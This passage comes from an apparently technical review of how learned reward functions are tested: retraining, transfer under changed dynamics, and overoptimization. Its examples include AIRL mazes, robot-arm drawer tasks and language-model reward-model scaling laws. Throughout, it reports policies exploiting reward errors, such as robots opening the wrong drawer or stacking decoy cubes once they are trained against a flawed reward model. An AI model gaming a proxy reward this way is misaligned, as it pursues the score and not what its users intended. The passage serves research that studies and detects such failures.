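McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the range of behavior the clips cover. With a budget of 8 million steps, the policy became good early, so most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A reward function fitted mostly to good clips has to distinguish fast running from slightly faster running, but little in the data determines how it scores a robot that can barely move, which is how a new policy starts out. This is a hypothesis based on clips from example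 runs. A direct test would add clips of poor running to the high-budget data and see whether retraining improves.

The effect did not appear in a smaller experiment on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent earns 10 for reaching a corner. Larger budgets at first helped both the jointly trained policies and the new ones, then made little difference. McKinney and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid, the policy either finds the best behaviour for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. In either case, the learned reward is unlikely to be good enough for a skilled policy but misleading for a new one.

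### High rewards in places the policy never went

Another experiment shows how poor coverage can make retraining fail. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 by 20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The jointly trained policies usually stayed there, so the data contained few visits to the outer room. Neural networks can output very high values for places missing from their training data. If the learned reward is higher at one of those places than anywhere in the inner room, the best policy under it leaves the inner room and goes to that place.

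With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the jointly trained ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then trained an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalized outputs as the reward. This barely changed the jointly trained policies, but every new policy did at least as well as the jointly trained one from the same run.

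Averaging helps because the networks are unlikely to make the same large error in the same place. Suppose the best reward in the inner room is 10 and the outer room has 200 cells that the policy never visited. Suppose also that each network's output in those cells varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the other cells and networks. A single network has about a 99% chance of giving more than 10 to at least one of these cells. The average of five networks has a standard deviation of 5/√5 ≈ 2.2, and its chance of exceeding 10 in any of them is less than 0.1%. Real networks make related errors in neighbouring cells and may share errors with one another, so the benefit is usually smaller.

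Gleave and colleagues built a reward by hand, called Mirage, that shows how much damage one such error can do. It equals the true PointMaze reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. New policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze, about as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards. An agent exploring at random rarely reaches that state, and an expert is even less likely to go there, so data from either would give little sign of the error.

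McKinney and colleagues caution that their true rewards and environments are simple. Retraining failures also occur in larger tasks, but the causes may differ, and ensembles or smaller budgets may not prevent these failures.

### Language models that leave the data behind

For language models, the standard procedure is to fit the reward model to comparisons of the initial policy's answers, then freeze it. As the policy trains, it soon gives answers unlike those the reward model learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, points out that accurate predictions on the original comparisons do not guarantee good behaviour once the answers have changed.

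In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) measured how a reward model's accuracy changed during policy training on a small artificial task. Each action was a point in the plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. They sampled pairs of actions from the current policy and counted how often the reward model ranked a pair in the same order as the true reward. The reward model was accurate for the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true return rose at first and then declined.

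They argue that more comparisons of the same kind may not help. When a reward model can't match the true reward everywhere, fitting concentrates its errors on answers the initial policy rarely gives. Their correction reuses the old comparisons but weights each one by the current policy's probability of producing that pair of answers, divided by the initial policy's. If the current policy is four times as likely to give one answer and half as likely to give the other, the pair gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. In the artificial task, refitting the reward model this way led to a nearly optimal policy after three stages.

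The evidence from their language-model experiments is harder to interpret. The task was to summarize posts, and a large reward model stood in for human judges. With a model of 1 billion parameters, ordinary PPO training produced summaries that beat the reference in 62.9% of cases, and the corrected method reached 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. But the method also penalizes movement away from the policy of the most recent stage instead of the initial policy. In a separate set of single runs, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so most of the gain came without any correction to the reward model. The correction was also very weak, because the experimenters raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a weight of 1 million into about 1.01.

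Human preferences provide more direct evidence. McKinney and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model predicted people's choices less well among the answers it scored higher, which are the ones training favours.

A learned reward does not always become less accurate as the policy trains, at least in short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. As the answers changed over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below their true accuracy, measured with an answer key that the reward had never used. This result covers one policy on questions with definite answers, and it doesn't show how well the reward would score a different model's answers.

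Some developers go back to the joint loop. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. The current policy generates the reward model's data, so the data covers the new answers. But if the developers later use the final reward model to train another language model, that model, like the new policies in PointMaze, is trained on a reward that was learned alongside a different policy.

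### Retraining as a control

A retrained policy doesn't get the series of corrected rewards that helped the jointly trained policy. But recorded data, the rules for ending episodes or a pretrained initial policy can still help it, so the experimenter also needs to compare the learned reward with an uninformative one.

Retraining may fail because of the optimizer even when the final reward function is correct, since the changing rewards of joint training can be easier to learn from. In the corridor of 100 steps, suppose the early reward functions gave a bonus for each step towards the doors, while the final one gives only the correct values of the doors. The jointly trained policy learned to walk towards the doors using the early functions, and now goes to the better door. A new policy trained only on the final function will almost certainly learn nothing in 1,000 steps.

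Poor shaping can also make a new policy fail. Sapora and colleagues found that learned rewards were often shaped so badly that a new policy needed a lot of training. They searched for a potential function that made retraining faster and added it to the reward. Any shortfall in the new policy's performance that this shaping removes was due to the optimizer.

When a new policy fails, experimenters can learn more about the cause by also scoring both policies with the frozen reward. Suppose the jointly trained policy has a true return of 90 and the new one has a true return of 20. If the new policy scores higher under the frozen reward, that reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order, however well the optimizer worked. If the jointly trained policy scores higher, the optimizer failed to find a policy that scores at least as well, and the reward may still be correct. Luo and colleagues ran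 a similar test in HalfCheetah, using the final discriminator to score recorded behaviour of known quality. In the two-room grid, McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, so the failures there came from the reward.

But successful retraining supports the reward only in the environments where the new policies trained. The reward that swaps states B and C would still pass a retraining test, and so would the one that was high whenever no goal block was visible. On McKinney and colleagues' 10 by 10 grid, the new policies did no worse with larger budgets, but the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps.

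## Why can a reward that works in one environment fail when the dynamics change?

When the wall in PointMaze moves, a policy trained in the original maze runs into it because the route it learned is now blocked. A policy trained there on the true reward would do the same, so the collision is no evidence against the learned reward. To test the learned reward, the experimenter has to keep it fixed and train a new policy in the changed maze. There is reason to doubt the reward only if the new policy fails too.

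### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues show how a change in dynamics can make a new policy fail, using two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy, which takes the direct route along the middle row. If the floor is slippery, the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction, and when the risk of slipping is large enough, the best policy for Cliff goes along the top row instead. The agent receives a penalty of 1 there to avoid falling off the cliff, which carries a penalty of 4.

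Suppose Cliff is the true reward but a researcher has learned Path. An agent trained on Path on a dry floor will behave perfectly. Under Cliff, though, the detour is worth taking once the chance of falling on the direct route exceeds roughly a quarter. On a floor where the agent falls half the time, an agent trained on Path will still take the direct route and lose 2 on average, while the detour would lose only 1.

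The rollout method cannot distinguish the two rewards on a dry floor, because a skilled agent never falls and so the penalty for falling never affects its return. A mistake in that penalty is like the swap of states B and C, which did no harm while the agent could reach A.

### Rewards that agree only on average

New dynamics can also expose a reward error in states that the agent visits often. Suppose an action leads to state u or state v with probability one half each. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 3 for u and −1 for v, so both average 1. If the probabilities change to 0.1 for u and 0.9 for v, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6.

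The return of a policy depends only on the average reward of each action in each state. Under the original dynamics, every policy therefore has the same return with either reward. Measuring returns there can't distinguish the two rewards, even with longer training, more seeds or retraining from scratch.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. They prove that it can leave a learned reward almost entirely unconstrained in a new environment. For any true reward, training dynamics and new dynamics, we can choose an average reward for each action in each state where its outcome probabilities have changed. Some redistribution of the true reward then produces exactly those averages in the new environment while keeping every action's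 average correct in training. In the example, rewards of −122.75 for u and 124.75 for v average 1 before the dynamics change and 100 afterwards.

The theorem requires a reward function that can depend on the next state. A function that depends only on the current state and the action cannot shift reward from one outcome to another. The theorem also doesn't cover actions whose outcome probabilities stay the same. It shows that a bad reward can fit the data, but doesn't establish that a learning algorithm will choose it.

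It also puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the probability of u falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, the rewards must be 81 and −79 to bring the average down from 1 to −0.6. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the same shift can't change the average by more than 0.18. Bounded rewards therefore give some protection against small changes in dynamics, such as the difference between a good simulator and the real world, although small errors can add up over a long task.

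Demonstrations can't rule out redistribution, because an expert who cares only about averages will act the same way under either reward. But people who compare clips can see whether u or v followed. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of clips determine the reward of every step that is possible in the training environment, assuming unlimited data, clips of any length and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Even then, comparisons don't determine the reward for impossible steps, some of which may become possible in a new environment. When a wall moves, for example, the agent can walk through the place where the wall used to stand.

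### Shaping that contains the old dynamics

Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but such a reward can depend on the training dynamics in another way. Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics when it uses the state that the agent actually enters. A function that receives only the state and the action can't do this. It can imitate shaping only if it has the next state from training built in. For an environment without randomness, Luo and colleagues write such a reward as

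r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the state that action a led to during training. If the action now leads somewhere else, the formula still uses the old state.

The five-state corridor is an example. With the optimal values as the potential, every step right earned 0 and every step left earned between −0.073 and −0.19. Suppose a learned reward attaches these numbers to the agent's two buttons, and the buttons are then swapped so that pressing "left" moves the agent right. Pressing "left" four times now takes the agent to the goal but earns a return of about −0.49 under the learned reward. Pressing "right" forever keeps the agent against the wall and earns 0. A new policy trained on this reward will therefore stay at the wall, and better optimization won't help. If the shaping had used the state the agent actually entered, walking to the goal would still earn 0 and staying at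 the wall would earn −0.729.

AIRL, the adversarial method from the PointMaze experiments, tends to learn rewards of this kind, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced it. In the simplest version, the discriminator computes the probability that a step came from the expert as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

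where f is the learned reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. If the policy comes to match the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step. This requires exp f(s, a) to equal π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. If the expert turns left at a junction 90% of the time, f is about −0.11 for left and −2.3 for right. The reward for turning left stays higher even if the wall moves and the only way to the goal is now on the right.

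Fu and colleagues split f into three terms:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state, so it can't favour an action directly. The other terms have the form of potential shaping and can absorb whatever the discriminator needs to know about the expert's choices. After training, the researcher discards h and keeps g as the reward. If the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment has no randomness, g equals the true reward plus a constant when training succeeds completely. (The constant still matters if the length of an episode depends on what the agent does.)

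The result also requires all states in the training environment to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from some state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A checkerboard on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step violates this condition, because the squares it can reach in one step from any given square all have the same colour. With a discount of 0.9, a learned reward could add 0.9 on every black square and −1 on every white one. These additions cancel over each pair of steps, so they don't affect the best policy. But if the agent can stand still in a new environment, it can stay on a black square and collect a discounted total of 9 from these additions. Fu and colleagues point out that letting the agent stay still during training would link the states.

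The theorem is also stated for random dynamics, but its condition is too weak there. If the next state is chosen at random whatever the action, all states are linked, as the condition requires, but the expert's choices have no effect and so reveal nothing about the reward.

### What happened when Fu and colleagues changed the environment

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" first tested its method, AIRL, in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state. The version of AIRL whose reward depended only on the state recovered this true reward. The version whose reward could also depend on the action learned which actions the expert preferred. Under new dynamics, the state-only reward produced an optimal policy, while the other reward produced one only slightly better than random.

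In a maze with a movable wall, the agent had to pass on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently led new policies to the goal. Policies trained on the state-action rewards tried to take the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The last test changed the agent's body. Fu and colleagues learned rewards from a four-legged robot, called the ant, as it ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained new policies. The table shows average true returns over five runs.

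| What the experimenters transferred | True return with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an older method, GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| Old policy from GAIL, which learns by imitation | −58.8 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. That is good evidence that the reward captured more than the expert's gait. But the policy earned only 41% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned, and the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the reward rather than the optimizer.

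The other rows are weaker evidence about the effect of dynamics. GAIL's row shows the result of running an old policy, so it measures whether a gait transfers, not whether a reward does. GAN-GCL already did badly on an ordinary ant, with a return of 460.6 against the expert's 1,537.9, so its rewards may have been poor before the legs changed.

State-only AIRL rewards failed to train new policies in PointMaze even with the wall in its original place, so removing the dependence on dynamics is not always enough. A state-only reward also can't express some things a user may want, such as a direct penalty on effort, which depends on the action. On the running task Half-Cheetah, with the environment unchanged, Fu and colleagues got a return of 891.9 from state-only AIRL and 1,839.8 from the version that could use actions. The difference was much smaller on the ordinary ant, at 1,089.3 against 1,238.6.

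Luo and colleagues try to keep the action as an input to the reward without learning the dynamics. Their method encodes the state and the action separately, and trains the encoders so that the codes contain as little information as possible about the next state. A reward computed from these codes can't easily include the next state's potential, because the codes don't contain enough information to predict that state. They report higher true returns than competing adversarial methods on four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics. The method may cause problems when the user cares about where an action leads, since it tends to remove that information too.

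### Rewards that rely on a coincidence

A reward may also use a feature that happens to accompany success in the training environment. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to drive by watching a person. A dashboard light comes on whenever the person brakes, so the system learns to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light is not why the person brakes.

The experimenters' own learned reward for the goal block relied on such a coincidence. The goal was always in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the learned function gave about 1 whenever it detected no goal. They had trained it under favourable conditions, by regression on the true reward for steps taken by an expert. To compute the true reward, a function has to find the goal in the image before the step and check whether the agent covers it in the image after the step. The experimenters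 varied each pixel and measured how much the output changed. The output depended mainly on the later image, so they suspected that the function was computing something other than the true reward.

In the grid with two goals, the learned reward function's outputs were wrong, but new policies still did well because the reward was higher at the goals (about 0) than everywhere else (slightly negative). Someone who checked the reward values in the new grid would therefore have rejected a function that the trained policy's return would have led them to accept.

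This function depended almost entirely on the state after the step, so requiring rewards to depend only on the state would not have prevented the mistake. In the expert's runs, the goal was missing from the scene only when the agent was standing on it, so the data did not determine the reward for scenes where the goal was missing for any other reason. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states in the new environment are very different. The learned reward in those states depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalizes.

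Michaud and colleagues found a similar coincidence in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward model relied on the score display, which changes when the agent earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step later, and that model relied on the position of the ball. Removing the display left the Breakout model's outputs unchanged but made the Seaquest model's outputs much noisier. A policy trained on the noisy reward still earned a broadly comparable true return. Both this change and the second goal alter what the agent sees more than how it moves, but as with a change in dynamics, the experimenter can't conclude from a large change in a reward's outputs that the best policy has changed, or from a good return that the reward is right.

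### Rewards that did transfer

Learned rewards can work well in new environments, sometimes with very different objects. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, learned rewards for a simulated robot arm and used them to train new policies. For picking up and placing, they learned a reward on 74 objects and reused it on 1,600 others. They also reused a reward learned on 10 taps for 50 new ones, and a reward learned on 4 cabinet doors for 6 new ones. The new policies did better with the learned rewards than with a simple reward for completing stages of the task. On the objects and taps, they did about as well as with rewards experts wrote by hand.

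Two features of the method help to explain this. The discriminators learn to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, not the expert from the agent, so their task doesn't disappear as the policy improves. The designers also divide each task into stages, such as grasping a door handle, opening the door and holding it still, and supply a test for each stage. In stage k, the reward is

k + ⅓ tanh(output of the discriminator for stage k).

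Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one, whatever the discriminators have learned. The handwritten stage tests therefore determine much of how the reward ranks states in the new environments, and the discriminators mainly guide the policy within each stage. This guidance is useful, because policies had limited success without it. But the experiment doesn't show that the learned part alone could express what the designers wanted. When Mu and colleagues reduced the picking task to a single stage, the learned reward failed to train policies on the new objects.

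Collecting demonstrations in several environments can also produce rewards that transfer. In the example with u and v, knowing that the average is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely gives one equation for two unknown rewards. A second environment with different probabilities gives another equation, and the two determine both rewards. An action with ten possible outcomes would need ten suitably different environments if the reward for each outcome could be anything. When the reward depends only on the state and the action, earlier work shows that two sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant.

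In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that requests demonstrations in the environments where the expert's behaviour should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still unknown. They prove a two-term bound on the learned reward's regret in any new environment. One term shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other depends on the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveals, so more demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce it.

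The test used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 expert runs and was then scored by its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. This loss is a form of regret that also accounts for how varied the agent's actions are. The table shows it multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some much more different than others |
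|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward in one environment gave worse results than copying the expert's actions there. The learned reward transferred better than the copied policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although people often prefer a reward because they expect it to transfer better.

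These results cover small environments, rewards that are linear in known features, and an expert who behaves as the algorithm assumes. If the expert behaves differently, Villin and colleagues add an error proportional to how far from optimal the expert is. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour is completely accurate. Extra environments make the expert's behaviour less ambiguous, but they don't correct a wrong model of the expert.

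### Retraining in changed environments as a control

Besides learning a reward in a changed environment, an experimenter can test one by retraining an agent on it there. How much the test reveals depends on the change. Suppose a risky action leads to either u or v. Its true reward is 3 if it leads to u and −1 if it leads to v, while the learned reward is 1 in both cases. A safe action earns 0.5 under both rewards, so an agent trained on the learned reward always takes the risky action.

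| Probability of u | True average of the risky action | Better action | True loss under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 | Risky | 0 |
| 0.5 (training) | 1 | Risky | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Risky | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Safe | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Safe | 1.1 |

Raising the probability of u from 0.5 to 0.95 changes the dynamics more than lowering it to 0.3, but only the lower probability reveals the error. The most useful environments are those where optimizing the learned reward produces different behaviour from optimizing the true reward and leaves the user noticeably worse off. The experimenter usually doesn't know which environments these are, but can look for other rewards that fit the same training data and choose an environment where they lead to different behaviour. If Path and Cliff both fit, a slippery floor will distinguish them. If the learned reward may depend on whether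 a goal is visible, the experimenter can add an object that removes the goals. Removing the outcome the agent has always chosen, such as state A, forces it to choose among the others.

Some drastic changes to the dynamics don't expose a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return, so optimizing even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

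An environment that helps an algorithm learn a reward may also be useless for this test. Villin and colleagues' algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. The expert in their model acts as randomly as it can when its choices don't affect its reward, so its wandering showed that the reachable squares were all worth the same. Every policy in such a maze therefore earns the same true reward, and a test based on that reward can't detect an error. The experimenter would have to look at the agent's behaviour instead. If the agent persistently heads for one square, it is pursuing something that isn't part of the true reward.

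Before attributing a failure to the learned reward, the experimenter should train a policy on the true reward in the changed environment. The robot with disabled legs might have been unable to move forwards at all, and only the return of 315.5 from a policy trained on the true reward shows that it could. New policies trained on the learned reward in the original environment should also succeed there. Even if both controls succeed, the failure may come from the optimizer. For instance, shaping based on distances in the old maze can lead a learner into a dead end in the new one.

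If the new policies succeed, the experimenter can rule out every reward whose best policies would have failed there, but other wrong rewards remain. In the example, an agent with the true reward switches to the safe action when the probability of u falls below 0.375. If an agent with a learned reward chooses correctly at 0.4 and at 0.35, it must switch somewhere between them, perhaps at 0.39. The remaining error can reduce the expected reward by at most 0.1 per choice, and tests at closer probabilities would lower that limit. No such limit applies to a state that the agent could not reach in any of the test environments, because the learned reward could have any value there without changing the test results.

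## How does the amount of optimization change the verdict on a reward?

Longer training in the same environment can expose a mistake in a learned reward, just as changing the dynamics can. The same wrong reward can therefore look good or bad depending on when the experimenter stopped training.

### How a penalty on distance reweights outcomes

Developers often limit optimization by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. Suppose every attempt at a task has one of a few outcomes. Write p₀(c) for the initial policy's probability of outcome c, p(c) for the trained policy's, and r(c) for the learned reward. Training then maximizes

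Σ p(c) r(c) − β Σ p(c) log(p(c) / p₀(c)).

The second sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β is the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't raise the total, so r(c) − β log(p(c)/p₀(c)) must be the same for every outcome. Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = p₀(c) exp(r(c)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each outcome's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

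A robot is meant to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and achieves little in the other 69%. Suppose a learned reward gives 0.8 to a success, 0.9 to opening the wrong drawer and 0.1 to the other failures.

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 69% | 0.33 |
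| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% | 0.1% | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |

A little more optimization raises an outcome's share exactly when its reward is above the current average. The success rate therefore rises until the average reward reaches 0.8, peaks at about 41% near β = 0.23, and then falls. Training on the reward doubles the success rate at β = 0.5 but makes the robot worse than no training at β = 0.05, so a researcher's verdict on the reward would depend on which β they used. The target policy from the earlier split of regret always opens the wrong drawer, and the reward looks good at β = 0.5 only because the optimizer gap is negative.

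Weak optimization isn't always safer, though. Suppose the reward gives 0.9 to a success and 0.8 to the wrong drawer. At β = 0.5, success rises to 40%, but the wrong drawer also rises from 14% to 27% because it scores far above the average attempt. With more training, at β = 0.05, the wrong drawer falls to 10% and success reaches 90%.

Under strong optimization, a tiny difference in reward can also decide what the policy does. If a success earns 0.8 and the wrong drawer 0.79, a perfect optimizer with no penalty always succeeds, but if the wrong drawer earns 0.81, it never succeeds. With the distance penalty at β = 0.5, the same change raises the share of wrong drawers by only about one percentage point. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses such jumps in general and proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy removes them, though it makes the policy somewhat less optimal. The distance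 penalty contains the same bonus, along with a fixed adjustment that favours what the initial policy already did.

### A robot that got better at the right drawer and the wrong one

The initial shares in the example come from *CriticHack*, which trained a simulated robot arm against Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. A success meant opening the middle drawer at least 54 mm. A wrong-object failure meant failing the task and pulling the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Both outcomes were measured from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer did not receive as input.

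Five training runs used Robometer as the reward, and five used the true reward, which was how far open the middle drawer ended up. Three more runs used a second reward model, RoboReward-8B. Each policy was then tested on the same 512 starting conditions, and some also ran on a physical robot, without further training, for 120 trials per reward.

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong object, real robot |
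|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the increase in wrong-object failures, which was at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and at most 4.1 in any run on the true reward. The optimizer and budget were the same, so the difference comes from the reward. On the real robot, the difference between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its direction is well supported but its size is not.

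These runs correspond to the upper rows of the example, where both outcomes grow at the expense of harmless failures. A further experiment reached the bottom row. The robot's policy turns random noise into movements, and the experimenters fixed 24 noise sequences and trained only a selector to choose among them. This raised Robometer's score by 0.42 to 0.49, compared with 0.06 when they retrained the whole network from the same policy. Full retraining had increased success by 8.4 points, but in two runs with trained selectors, success fell from 22 of 128 attempts to 8, and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Selectors trained on the true reward succeeded 112 times, so a much higher success rate was possible. The verdict therefore reverses between the two experiments, although they share a reward model and an underlying policy. They differ in method as well as in the amount of optimization,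 so their results don't lie on a single curve.

### Why rising success and good accuracy both missed it

Failures involving the wrong drawer became more common after training, but the success rate did not reflect this because failures fell overall. Before training, 83% of attempts failed, and about one in six of those failures involved the wrong drawer. After training on Robometer, 73% failed, about one in three of them involving the wrong drawer.

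Accuracy was no help because most failures were easy to recognize. A common measure is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. For Robometer on the initial policy's attempts, this was 0.85, which looks respectable. Against failures that achieved little it was 0.91, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.54, hardly better than a coin toss. Since 83% of the failures were of the easy kind, they dominated the average. Even a reward model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would have reached 0.76. (For related reasons, a low average error on test data doesn't guarantee low regret.)

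Whether optimization would make wrong-object failures more common depended on how they scored relative to the attempts they could replace. Robometer gave these failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts together. Wrong-object failures and successes both scored above the overall average, so under the reweighting rule both would become more common.

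The experimenters also used this explanation to make predictions, which makes it more convincing than if they had only fitted it afterwards. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy mostly picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The experimenters therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when the decoy stood in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with that placement. They disappeared when the cubes were swapped, and also in a third arrangement that mixed in a blue decoy.

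The prediction depended on knowing which outcomes compete. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks scored about 0.52 against 0.34 for all attempts, so a comparison with the overall average would have predicted an increase that did not happen. *CriticHack* proposes comparing the competing outcomes as a check before training, and this check was right in all nine main studies, seven of them predicted in advance. A user with a new task would first have to work out which outcomes compete.

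The experimenters also repaired the reward. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. A robot that has opened the wrong drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the true reward, and on the physical robot the wrong-object rate was 10.8%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset made the difference. A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever another object had moved, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because successful attempts nearly always nudged a neighbouring drawer. The repair needs a simulator and someone who already knows that the other drawers shouldn't count.

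### The older curves, and what came after

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements of this effect in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, fitted smaller reward models to its choices, and optimized against those by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The true reward first rose and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The true reward gained was close to

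d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. They chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then checked it at 60,000, where it still held.

On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with the number of answers n. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at about 150 answers per prompt and reaches zero at about 24 million. An experimenter who tests a reward model with best-of-16 sampling may never get near the part of the curve where the model's errors matter.

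Random noise in the learned reward does not explain the fall in true reward. If the true reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high learned reward keeps raising the true reward on average, though by less than the learned reward rises. With equal variances, it rises half as much. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as those Ackermann and colleagues found once the policy had moved outside the reward model's training data.

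Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved but did not improve the true reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agent's model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often collected more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true return dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so results from weaker agents gave little warning.

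The language-model results agree only in part. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model more. The true reward of both policies peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Two sizes of one kind of model are limited evidence, and capability in the other study included longer training, which is itself more optimization. It seems safest to expect a more capable agent to do more damage when it can reach behaviour that weaker agents can't, but not just because it is larger.

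*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curves also fits results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods overoptimize too. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

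σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), further movement can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. The limit grows extremely slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation. The bound shows where more optimization stops being useful, not where it begins to do harm, which depends on the mistakes in the particular reward model.

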